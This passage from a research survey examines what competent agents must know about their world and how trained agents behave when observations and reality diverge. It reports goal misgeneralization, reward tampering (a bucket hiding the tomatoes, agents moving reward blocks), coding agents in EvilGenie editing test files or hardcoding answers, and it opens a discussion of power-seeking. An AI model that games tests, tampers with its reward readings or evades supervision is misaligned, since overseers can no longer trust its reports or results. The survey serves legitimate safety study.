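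In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that an agent's policy contains no information about the transition probabilities if the agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve on the very next step. For example, a robot that only has to have a full tank one step from now should pump whether the pump works 70% or 90% of the time. Even an agent with long-term goals can be ignorant of rare transitions, because the bound allows an error that is large relative to $P$ when $P$ is very small.

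They also tested the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tried, the agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered model's average error still fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but Richens and colleagues note that the agent may never use it to plan. They also leave open what an agent would have to know about latent variables in a partially observed world.

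### When all states look alike

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) addresses that question and also allows the agent to act at random. Random choices require a stricter standard of competence, with $\delta$ below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two buttons always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the pump. For agents that meet this standard, the bound is similar to the original one. With 100 pumping attempts, $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is again at most about 0.07.

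The same bound holds if the agent receives only observations, even if every state produces the same one. Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive", since such an agent can't see any difference between states.

Suppose we cover the tank and disconnect the gauge, so the robot can no longer tell when the tank is empty. The goal is still to pump an empty tank ten times, and the robot can do this by pumping and waiting at random for long enough, since the goal counts only attempts on an empty tank. The delay doesn't matter because there is no deadline or discounting. The blind robot therefore succeeds exactly as often as one that can see the water, provided that it presses the right button at the start. To choose that button, it needs to know the pump's success rate.

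So the goals require the agent to have information about how the latent state changes, but not about its current value. After its first action, the optimal agent in this proof acts at random, without a belief state or memory. A blind robot could not have learned the pump's success rate from its observations. That information would have to come from its designers or from a training signal that depended on the actual water.

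This is possible because the goals refer to latent states. As Cifuentes observes, the agent can achieve such a goal without knowing it has done so. If the goals were about observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the covered-tank example, the observation never changes, so the robot would have nothing to predict. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions one could recover from an agent with goals of this kind. The proof also depends on unlimited time. Cifuentes warns that penalising delay might make the result false, because acting at random would no longer be optimal.

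For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough in a fully observed world. We could ask the robot to bet either that its first few pumping attempts all work or that the first one fails. If it bets on success when all of the first three attempts must work, but on failure when all of the first four must, the pump's success rate is between 0.68 and 0.72.

### State as a set of predictions

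Goals about observations need a different notion of what there is for an agent to know. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) introduced one, the predictive state representation, which Murphy's textbook also describes. A test is a sequence of actions paired with a sequence of observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A set of tests is a predictive state representation if their predictions determine the predictions for all other tests. An agent that keeps these few predictions up to date can therefore discard its history.

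Their example has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the rightmost position. The observation is always 0, except that resetting from the rightmost position gives 1. Right after a reset, another reset is certain to give 1. After one or two floats the probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. A window of recent observations can't track this probability exactly, however long it is, because there may have been more floats than the window holds. Two predictions, both defined without reference to position, are enough to track it exactly: the probability that a reset now would give 1, and the probability that a reset after one more float would.

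Littman and colleagues prove that every finite POMDP has a predictive representation with no more tests than the smallest equivalent POMDP has latent states. In this representation, the agent keeps predictions for those tests, and the prediction for every other test is a weighted sum of them. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) gives the exact number of tests needed. It is the rank of a table of predictions with a row for every history and a column for every test, meaning the smallest number of columns from which weighted sums can produce all the others.

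For the tank with a gauge that is right 90% of the time, the predictions and the belief carry the same information. If the tank doesn't change, the probability that the next reading is "full" is $0.1 + 0.8b$, where $b$ is the believed probability that the tank is full, so that probability determines $b$. An agent that predicts its readings perfectly must therefore distinguish any two histories that lead to different beliefs.

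Suppose the tank also has a second chamber that affects neither the gauge nor the first chamber. A POMDP with the second chamber has four latent states and one without it has two, but both assign the same probability to every test after every history. An agent can therefore succeed on tests of observations without representing the second chamber, even if the tank's owner cares more about it than about the first. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) treats some observability as a necessary condition for identifying latent states from data. The data must also include enough different actions, because two POMDPs that differ only in the effects of an untried action produce the same data.

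A difference between latent states could still affect the reward without ever affecting an observation. Training on that reward could then teach an agent something about the difference, as with the blind robot, but no test of the agent's predictions about observations would reveal what it had learned.

### What it costs to merge two histories

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that competent agents need memory by turning tests of this kind into bets. After some history, the agent is told which actions will follow and bets on whether the observations will fall in a given set. The actions are then carried out, and the resulting observations determine whether the agent wins. For example, the tank robot might bet on whether most of its next 101 readings will be "full".

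If the event has probability $p$, the best bet wins with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + m$, where $m = |p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$ is the margin. Nayebi measures regret as the share of that success rate that the agent loses. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability $w$, its regret is

$$w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

When $p = 0.9$, always betting on the less likely outcome wins 10% of the time instead of 90%, a regret of 0.89. The regret is zero when $p = 0.5$, because both bets win equally often. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can make the wrong bet when one outcome is clearly more likely.

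The histories "full, full, full, empty" and "empty, empty" end in the same observation. For a tank that doesn't change, the probability that most of the next 101 readings are "full" is about 0.99 after the first history and 0.01 after the second. A robot that remembers only its latest reading is in the same internal state after both, so it must bet that most will be "full" with the same probability in each case. Whatever that probability is, the robot's chances of being wrong in the two cases add up to 1.

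Nayebi's theorem turns this into a bound. Let $q$ be the probability that a randomly drawn pair of histories and test has two properties: the agent's memory is the same after both histories, and the event has a probability of at least $\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma$ after one and at most $\tfrac{1}{2} - \gamma$ after the other. (Here $\gamma$ is a margin, not the discount factor.) The agent's average regret is then at least

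$$q \cdot \frac{c(\gamma)}{2}, \qquad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1 + 2\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.4$, $c(\gamma)$ is $1.6/1.8$, or 0.89. If $q = 0.5$, the regret is at least $0.5 \times 0.89 / 2$, or about 0.22. We can check this for events with probabilities of exactly 0.9 and 0.1. On a merged pair, the agent wins half of its bets on average when it could have won 90%, a relative loss of 44%. If half of the draws are like this and it bets perfectly on the rest, the average loss is 22%.

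Conversely, an agent with an average regret below 0.22 on this set of bets can't be merging such histories half of the time. This holds for any architecture and for agents that act at random, and it requires good performance only on average. (The same method gives a version of Richens and colleagues' theorem that requires low regret only on average, which is closer to the conditions of their experiment.)

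The theorem rules out forgetting, but it doesn't require the memory to contain a belief about the latent state. A memory that only stores the history, as an untrained recurrent network's may, also satisfies the theorem because it keeps different histories distinct.

### Bets that reveal probabilities

An agent loses no expected reward by merging two histories when the best bet is the same after both. If an event has a probability of 0.6 after one history and 0.9 after another, the agent should bet on it in both cases, which it can do without distinguishing the histories.

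Nayebi proves that this gap can't be closed with more bets of the same kind. The proof uses a world with four latent states. The world starts in one of two states that look identical, then produces either 0 forever or 1 forever, whatever the agent does. The probability that it produces all zeros is some number $r$ above one half. For every such $r$, the best bet is that an event will happen if it includes the all-zeros sequence, and that it won't otherwise. An agent could therefore bet perfectly on every test without its choices revealing whether $r$ is 0.6 or 0.9.

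The repair is to offer the same test at several prices. The agent chooses between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability $\lambda$. Suppose there are ten tickets, with $\lambda$ at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent that knows the event has a probability of 0.9 prefers the event to the nine cheapest tickets, and one that knows the probability is 0.6 prefers it to six. The share of tickets the agent turns down is an estimate of its probability. With $K$ tickets and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error of this estimate is at most

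$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

With ten tickets, the typical error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and at most 0.15 for an agent with 1% regret. With one ticket, even a perfect agent's estimate could be off by 0.5, so we would learn only which side of one half the probability is on.

Together, these results show that what an agent must know depends on its tasks. To do well on simple bets, an agent must distinguish histories that call for opposite confident predictions, while doing well on bets at many prices requires knowing the probabilities themselves. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish things its goals never test.

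Nayebi also shows that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same bets, and neither keeps distinctions it doesn't need, then their memory states are the same up to relabelling. Trained networks probably don't meet the second condition. For example, Mikulik and colleagues' networks seemed to keep distinctions that the optimal agent drops.

### Which hidden differences an agent has to remember

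Hidden facts about the world can call for different actions even in ordinary tasks, which rarely consist of bets. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that isn't told which of several versions of a world it is in. Suppose two versions require different actions in a state that looks the same in both, and every near-optimal agent passes through that state. An agent that is near-optimal in both versions must then have a different memory in each version when it reaches that state.

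If the agent's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, it reaches the state at step $t$ with probability at least $\rho$, and a wrong action there lowers the return from then on by at least $\Delta$, then its chance of a wrong action there is at most $\varepsilon / (\rho \gamma^t \Delta)$, where $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. Suppose this bound is 10% in each version. The agent's actions then differ sharply between the versions. Because its actions depend on its memory, the two distributions of memory states must also differ, by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

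Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with ForkWorld, in which a corridor leads to a fork with one arm up and the other down. The agent sees its position and which end it should reach. In half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by trying them. The table shows success rates over eight training runs. It also shows how accurately a linear probe could decode from the agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped, once the agent had tried an arm and returned to the fork.

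| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Window of three steps | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, sees positions and its own actions | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The agent without memory did worse than the 50% it could have got by sticking to one arm. It often wandered around the fork until time ran out, because training pushed it towards opposite actions for the same observation. A recurrent agent that was told whether the controls were swapped also scored only 0.78, so the recurrent agents' failures probably had more to do with training than with detecting the swap.

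When an agent first arrives at the fork, it can't know whether the controls are swapped, and the probe did no better than chance. No agent can choose the right action in both versions at that point, so the theorem's assumption of near-optimal behaviour fails. The experiment therefore illustrates the idea behind the theorem but doesn't test its bound. The probe's success on later visits is also weak evidence of inference, because the probe could succeed by reading a memory that only recorded "pressed up, moved down".

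An agent need not separate two versions in memory if they call for the same actions everywhere, however different they are otherwise. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about uncertainty in general. Being unsure of the physical state causes no loss if one action is best in all the states the agent considers possible. If those states require conflicting actions, no policy based on the same observations can avoid a loss. If the tank robot should pump whether the water is low or gone, it can be competent without distinguishing the two.

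This makes it unlikely that a capable agent knows every part of its world equally well. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) calls it unrealistic to expect a general agent to know the transition probabilities everywhere, and tries to identify which ones it needs for a given set of goals. On the web, for instance, a whole task may depend on a single step such as logging in.

### Recovering the dynamics from Q-values

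The results so far infer knowledge from what agents do. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from an agent's value estimates instead. They study agents that learn a Q-function for each of several goals in a fully observed world. If $V(s',g)$ is the value of state $s'$ for goal $g$, the Bellman equation is

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)\big]$$

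Normally the environment determines $P$ and the agent learns $Q$. Letcher and colleagues instead solve for $P$ from the agent's learned values and the reward functions.

One goal usually isn't enough to determine an action's transition probabilities. Suppose an action can lead to three states, for which the bracket in the equation is 1, 0.5 and 0, and the action's Q-value is 0.5. The action might always lead to the second state, or it might lead to each of the other two half the time. A second goal can distinguish these cases. If its brackets are 0, 1 and 0, the Q-value for that goal is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

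Each goal adds one such equation. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for almost any choice of reward functions, as many goals as there are states are enough to determine $P$ when outcomes are random, and one goal is enough when every action has a fixed outcome. However, for any number of states from four upwards, they show that there are worlds in which no single reward function would reveal $P$, even to someone who knew the Q-values for every policy and discount factor. An agent trained on one reward can therefore have perfect values that don't determine the dynamics of its world.

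In practice, agents trained on a few goals have revealed more about their environment than the theorems guarantee. One experiment trained agents on four goals in Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. All four goals were about the position of the fingertip. The agents' Q-values were rough, with an error equal to 57% of the variance in the true values, but the model extracted from them had an error of about 0.01%. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal on new goals, including reaching a particular joint speed, which none of the training goals had rewarded. Agents that earned more reward also tended to contain more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

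Letcher and colleagues exclude partially observed worlds, but the Bellman equation for histories suggests how their result would change there. Its unknowns are the probability of the next observation and the average reward, $R(h,a)$, so solving it would give predictions about observations, but not about latent states unless the rewards depend on them. For example, if a goal gives a reward of 1 when the tank is full and counts only the present step, its accurate value after each history is $b$, the probability that the tank is full. An agent with accurate values for one such goal per latent state would therefore have the whole belief state.

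Cifuentes' proof requires only that the agent act well, which it can do without knowing whether the tank is full. A stronger requirement is that the agent predict, from moment to moment, how well it will do on goals that depend on the water. To do that, it needs an estimate of the water level. Recurrent Q-learning trains a network to make such predictions, but usually for a single reward, which may not require the full belief.

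### Knowledge without a goal

In another of Letcher and colleagues' experiments, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They trained one agent on four goals about the car's position and another on four goals about its speed. The models they extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so the agents had learned nearly the same dynamics, including the same mistakes, despite their different goals.

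Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older kinds of inference. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. Their method derives a model from a policy and a goal, so the goal must be known in advance. Nayebi's bets and Yamin and colleagues' tasks also specify the goal, and Letcher and colleagues need to know the rewards.

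Two tank robots could therefore meet every condition in these theorems, carry out any goal we gave them, and know equally well how often the pump works and how far to trust the gauge. One might still value the water while the other values "full" readings. Both would need that knowledge to get what they value, and the theorems don't determine which goal either robot would pursue if we didn't give it one.

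## What do trained agents do when observations and the world come apart?

A tank robot that values the water and one that values "full" readings act alike as long as the gauge works. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to break the correlation between the water level and the readings, which held throughout training, and see which of the two each robot pursues.

This works only if the robot can tell that the correlation no longer holds. Suppose we train an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner, then move the cheese to the middle, and the agent still goes to the corner. It may value the corner, or it may value cheese and have a false belief about where the cheese is. If it gives only a 30% chance that the yellow thing in the middle is cheese and a 70% chance that the cheese is in its usual place, it is more likely to find cheese by going to the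 corner.

The experimenter therefore needs separate evidence of what the agent knows. One test is to train a copy of the robot to press one button when the gauge is jammed and another when it works. If the copy learns this much faster than an untrained network, the original probably already had most of the necessary knowledge. The experimenter can also compare the robot's behavior after two histories that end in the same observation, only one of which shows the gauge jamming. If the robot acts differently in any way, it has registered the difference. If it acts the same, it may have missed the jam or registered it without it affecting its actions.

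*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the phenomenon as an agent staying competent in a new situation but pursuing a goal other than the intended one. The definition also requires that the agent be able to pursue the intended goal in that situation. The paper provisionally counts an agent as having an ability if a little extra training brings it out. When the researchers turned one agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This was a failure of ability, so it isn't evidence about the agent's goals.

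### Competent agents with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using simple video games with randomly generated levels.

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun: the coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place | Ran to the end, mostly ignoring the coin |
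| Maze: the cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze: the reward is for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests: twice as many chests as keys, with a reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chests |

The reward was correct in every case. In CoinRun, for example, the coin was worth 10 points and nothing else was worth any.

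These agents had a critic, so the researchers could compare its value estimates with the agent's behaviour. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor just moved right, so anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from its value function would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

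It is less clear whether the agent knew where the coin was. Nothing in training required it to tell a coin from the wall beside it, so it may never have learned to recognise one. But it missed the coin less often than a policy that treats coins as invisible, so it did detect coins to some extent. In Keys and Chests, the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. That looks like a mistake about the world, whatever the agent valued.

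These agents were feed-forward networks with no memory, so none of them inferred anything from a history. The mazes fit on one screen, while CoinRun's view scrolls with the character and shows only part of a level.

A few levels that break the correlation can be enough to correct the agent's goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show why a small share of such levels is sometimes not enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner still performs optimally in the other 99%, so its average return is at most one percentage point below the maximum. Training that stops within a point of the maximum can therefore produce such an agent.

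In two of the three tasks, agents under ordinary training kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough. The grids were again fully visible, and the agents had no memory.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on those levels more often. The most flexible version, which received the exact best return for each level, avoided most of the problem at every nonzero share of such levels they tested, down to one in 100,000. With estimated returns, the same version did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The remedy also requires a reliable reward in the levels that break the correlation. For the tank robot, someone would have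 to check the water whenever the gauge jammed.

Continuing to learn in new levels without reward information may also help. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent generalised correctly when it did this in the test levels.

A single pair of test objects reveals little about what an agent values. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, some of them for one goal and then another. They then offered each agent all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and gave each object a score such that

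$$\Pr(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents were this consistent even though training had never required them to choose between such objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem result suggested. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, so the latest reward does not fully predict what an agent will pursue.

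Shah and colleagues' examples come closer to meeting the condition that the agent can tell what has changed. In one, an agent in a fully observed gridworld collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. One agent was trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result, although it could see that no monsters were left.

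Another of their tasks does need memory. An agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. A partner that knows the order leads at first, then disappears, and the agent has to remember the order. The agent receives its past reward as an input. In the test, the partner visits the spheres in a wrong order and never leaves. The agent kept following it, was penalized repeatedly, and scored far below a policy that moves at random.

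The agent's history included the penalties, so it could in principle have worked out that its partner was wrong. But its partners in training were always right, so it may never have learned to treat a penalty as evidence about its partner. An experimenter could remove the partner and see whether the agent changes its order after a penalty. If it does, it can use penalties, and ignorance becomes a weaker explanation for why it kept following a partner that was wrong.

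All these tests separate two features of the world that are both real and visible to the agent, such as the coin and the end of the level. The results show that training can lead an agent to base its behaviour on the wrong feature, but not whether the agent values a thing or its appearance. Finding that out requires a test in which the appearance can change while the thing stays the same.

### Agents that can alter their own readings

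*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small garden environment that tests what agents do when their observations don't match the world. The agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One cell holds a bucket that the agent can put over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. The researchers also keep a hidden score that counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

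*AI Safety Gridworlds* tested two learning algorithms, and both ended up with high rewards but low hidden scores. The agents learned to change their observations instead of watering the tomatoes.

Leike and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the agent can't be expected to know that the bucket changes only what it sees, when the cell might just as well turn on a sprinkler. They class only a different gridworld as partially observable, but an agent wearing the bucket can't see the tomatoes' real condition. An agent that knew how tomatoes dry could work out that about half would be dry after 23 steps, since $0.97^{23} \approx 0.5$. These agents had no memory for counting steps, and they had no incentive from the reward to learn about drying under the bucket. We would expect their behaviour both from an agent that values how the tomatoes look and from one that mistakes the bucket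 for a sprinkler.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) moved the problem into a three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The agent sees the world in first person, so the task is partially observed. The distance between two blocks on the floor determines the reward the agent receives, so anything that moves the blocks changes that reward. The researchers also record the true reward for apples and use it for evaluation.

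In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents built on R2D2, a recurrent Q-learning agent.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from the reward shown by the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Learns from the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Learns from approval of the action it takes | 26% | 9.5 |
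| Learns from approval of a separately drawn action | 12% | 11.9 |

The first agent went straight to the blocks, carried them about and ignored the apples. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in place, so they recommend comparing an agent with a baseline. The second agent can serve as a baseline because it had no incentive to touch the blocks. The blocks moved in only 6% of its episodes, so accidents can't account for the first agent's 78%.

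In the last two rows, a network standing in for a human supervisor scores how good an action is in the long run, and the agent maximises the score for the current step alone. That removes any reason to cross the room to reach the blocks, but the agent still grabs them when they are close by. In the last row, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and receives a score for the other. Suppose tampering adds an amount $c$ to whatever score arrives. For a policy-gradient agent, the average update is then

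$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big]$$

where $k$ is the scored action and $\delta(k)$ its true score. The term with $c$ vanishes because $c$ doesn't depend on $k$ and $\nabla \log \pi(k)$ averages to zero. Tampering still inflates scores, but it no longer reinforces the action that did the tampering. A policy-gradient agent of this kind tampered in 6% of episodes, the same rate as the agent with the true reward.

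In the garden and blocks examples, the agents pursued a reading rather than the state of the world, but the reading was what the engineers had rewarded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes a goal that designers specified wrongly from one that an agent generalised wrongly. The agent under the bucket is a case of the first, because it did what its reward function rewarded.

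Testing how agents generalise would need a different design from that of the garden and block experiments. Engineers would fix the blocks to the floor during training, so that the reward from apples always matched the reading from the blocks, and free them only afterwards. The tank robot's lever is similar, since it is disconnected in training and connected later. The agent would also need some experience of what moving a block does, perhaps from a separate task, so that it understood the new option.

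### The villager under the leaves

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case in VPT, a larger agent that acts on a history of observations. VPT is a transformer with 250 million parameters that plays Minecraft. It learned first from 70,000 hours of human play and then through reinforcement learning, with a diamond pickaxe as the final goal. It sees the last 128 frames, about six seconds of play. At the start of an episode, it normally walks to the nearest tree and punches the trunk until it has four logs.

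Villagers in Minecraft can wear brown. When some stood under tree leaves, VPT sometimes attacked them, but it stopped after they ran off. The researchers then replaced a tree's trunk with a villager and used invisible blocks to keep the villager in place. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

Jucys and colleagues say that VPT mistook the villager for a tree trunk, but they also call the case goal misgeneralisation, which is a different explanation. If VPT's goal was to get wood and it misidentified the villager as wood, only its belief was wrong. If it had been trained to punch whatever looked brown and upright under something green, correcting that belief would not stop the punching.

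The details don't settle whether VPT mistook the villager for a tree or was only responding to a pattern. VPT normally opens its inventory after attacking a tree, and in one episode it did so after attacking the villager and found nothing there. It may have been checking for the logs it expected, or just carrying out the next step of a routine. It also lost interest in villagers who ran away, perhaps because it had realised they weren't trees, or only because the pattern had gone. A visualisation of one layer of the network showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree, which favours a mistaken belief.

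Another result suggests that the villager didn't look exactly like a tree trunk to VPT. When VPT stands in front of a real tree, its probability of attacking is often above 99.99%. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers prevented VPT from attacking whenever that probability was below 99%. VPT then left the villager alone and chopped a real tree. This result alone doesn't show that VPT recognised a villager.

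A follow-up test could use VPT's memory. In one set of episodes, VPT watches the villager walk in from open ground and stop under the leaves. In the other, the villager is standing there from the start. The last frame is identical in both, and the walk happens within the last six seconds, so it is still in VPT's memory. If VPT attacks less often after seeing the walk, it has used evidence about what the object is, and the original attacks probably involved a mistaken belief. If it attacks just as often, the experimenter has to check whether VPT detected the walk at all, for example by training a copy to approach trees and avoid villagers in the same two situations. Equal attack rates would suggest that VPT's target is the visual pattern itself only if the copy learns to do this quickly.

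VPT samples its actions from a probability distribution, so the test needs many episodes. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15% at the usual significance level would require about 120 episodes of each kind, or about 60 hours of processor time at the 15 minutes per episode that Jucys and colleagues report. They studied a single trained copy of VPT and point out that another, trained from different random starting weights, might treat the villager differently.

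### Language models in the garden

A language-model agent also acts on a history, which is the text in its context. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to four models. The prompts contained the grid and the available actions, but no description of the goal or the reward.

In the tomato garden, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 for tomatoes that looked watered and 3.41 for tomatoes that were actually watered. Çağatan and Zhao consider this gap consistent with exploiting the bucket. But GPT-5-mini was far from maximizing the first score, since an agent that put on the bucket and kept it on could have reached around 55. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's two scores were equal.

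The two scores can also differ when an agent isn't trying to raise the visible one. In another gridworld, crossing a certain tile carries a 30-point penalty, but the agent sees the penalty only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. A model that ignored the supervisor and crossed the tile once in every episode would show an average gap of 15 points. The four models' gaps ranged from 13.5 to 17.1, and Çağatan and Zhao report that the models took the short path across the tile whether or not the supervisor was there.

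A false belief can make an agent act as if it had good values. One gridworld tests whether an agent lets its operators interrupt it or first disables the switch. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a near-perfect hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile, marked "I", for an item to collect. When the interruption froze it in place, it concluded that it had picked up the item.

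### Coding agents that pass tests without solving the task

For a coding agent, the test results are the observation. The latent state includes whether the program does what the user needs, and the agent can often make the tests pass without meeting those needs.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily write the expected answers into their programs or edit the test files. The researchers looked for such behaviour with held-out tests, a language model judge and a check for edited files, and compared these methods with human review. They saw OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code explicitly game the tests, and they saw what they call misaligned behaviour in those two agents and Google's Gemini CLI. The judge worked well in clear cases, and the held-out tests added little.

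*SpecBench* (2026) covers longer projects. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that check features in isolation. Held-out tests then combine the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the held-out ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

*SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but honest mistakes would produce a gap too. Features that work separately often fail together, and larger programs contain more mistakes. The gap was also wider for smaller models, as we would expect if limited skill caused part of it. Edited test files and memorised answers are better evidence of reward hacking, because an agent that tries to solve the problem and fails doesn't produce them. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*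 (2026) uses a set-up similar to the tank robot's lever. Its research agents can sometimes edit the program that scores them, while a separate evaluator recomputes the result.

Even an edited test file doesn't show what an agent believed, since the agent may have thought the test was wrong. If a model wrote "this passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem" and then submitted the program, that would largely rule out a false belief that the program worked. An admission made only when asked is weaker evidence, because the model may not have considered the difference earlier. The statement also has to show that the model knew its behavior didn't accomplish the task. In a gridworld boat race, GPT-5-mini noted in its reasoning that it had been moving back and forth between two cells, and carried on. The note shows that it noticed what it was doing, but not that it knew the task was to complete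 laps.

An agent that knows the difference and still games the tests may not value seeing them pass. It may have read the request as "make these tests pass". If its training rewarded passing tests, it may be pursuing the score it will receive, as the reward specified. Or gaming may be a habit that training strengthened, with no goal behind it. Shah and colleagues describe a language model with such a habit. After ten examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values, the model responded to "6 + 2" by asking "What's 6?"

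These explanations make different predictions, provided that the agent can solve the task honestly and believes what the experimenter tells it.

| Why the agent games the tests | Told that the program must work on all inputs | Told that hidden tests alone decide its score | An honest solution would pass more visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misread the request | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| It wants the highest final score | Continues | Stops | Stops |
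| It values seeing tests pass | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Habit | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Only the third row describes a value over observation patterns, and the last two changes together are enough to identify it. An agent with such a value keeps gaming the tests when only hidden tests decide its score, but stops when an honest solution would pass more visible tests. Counts of how often agents game tests, such as those in *EvilGenie*, don't distinguish between the rows.

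Çağatan and Zhao tried something like the first change in the boat race. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, so a good part of its failure came from not knowing the task. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without any instruction, and they conclude that unclear instructions aren't the main problem. But the remaining gap between 22 and 48 is between two different models, and the weaker one may be worse at driving laps.

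GPT-5-mini's behaviour in the boat race is relevant to the last column. It collected an average visible reward of 9, compared with 24 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which drove laps. Since laps earned more visible reward, GPT-5-mini's loop looks more like a habit than an attempt to maximise that reward. However, its prompt didn't explain what earned reward, so it may have lacked the information that laps would earn more.

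## How would values over observations change an agent's instrumental incentives?

Two agents can value different things and still pursue some of the same subgoals. A robot that fills a water tank needs electricity whether it values the water or the "full" readings. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals favour the same subgoals, such as staying operational, gaining resources and keeping options open. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces the idea to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. If it is right, we can predict some of an agent's subgoals without knowing what it values.

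Which instrumental incentives most goals give an agent depends on whether we count goals about the state of the world, about what the agent observes, or about what it does.

### Counting goals

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the claim for Markov decision processes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the theorem covers most, not all, reward functions and only environments with certain symmetries. Many environments in which the agent can be shut down have these symmetries.

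Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions. In the notation of Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, this is

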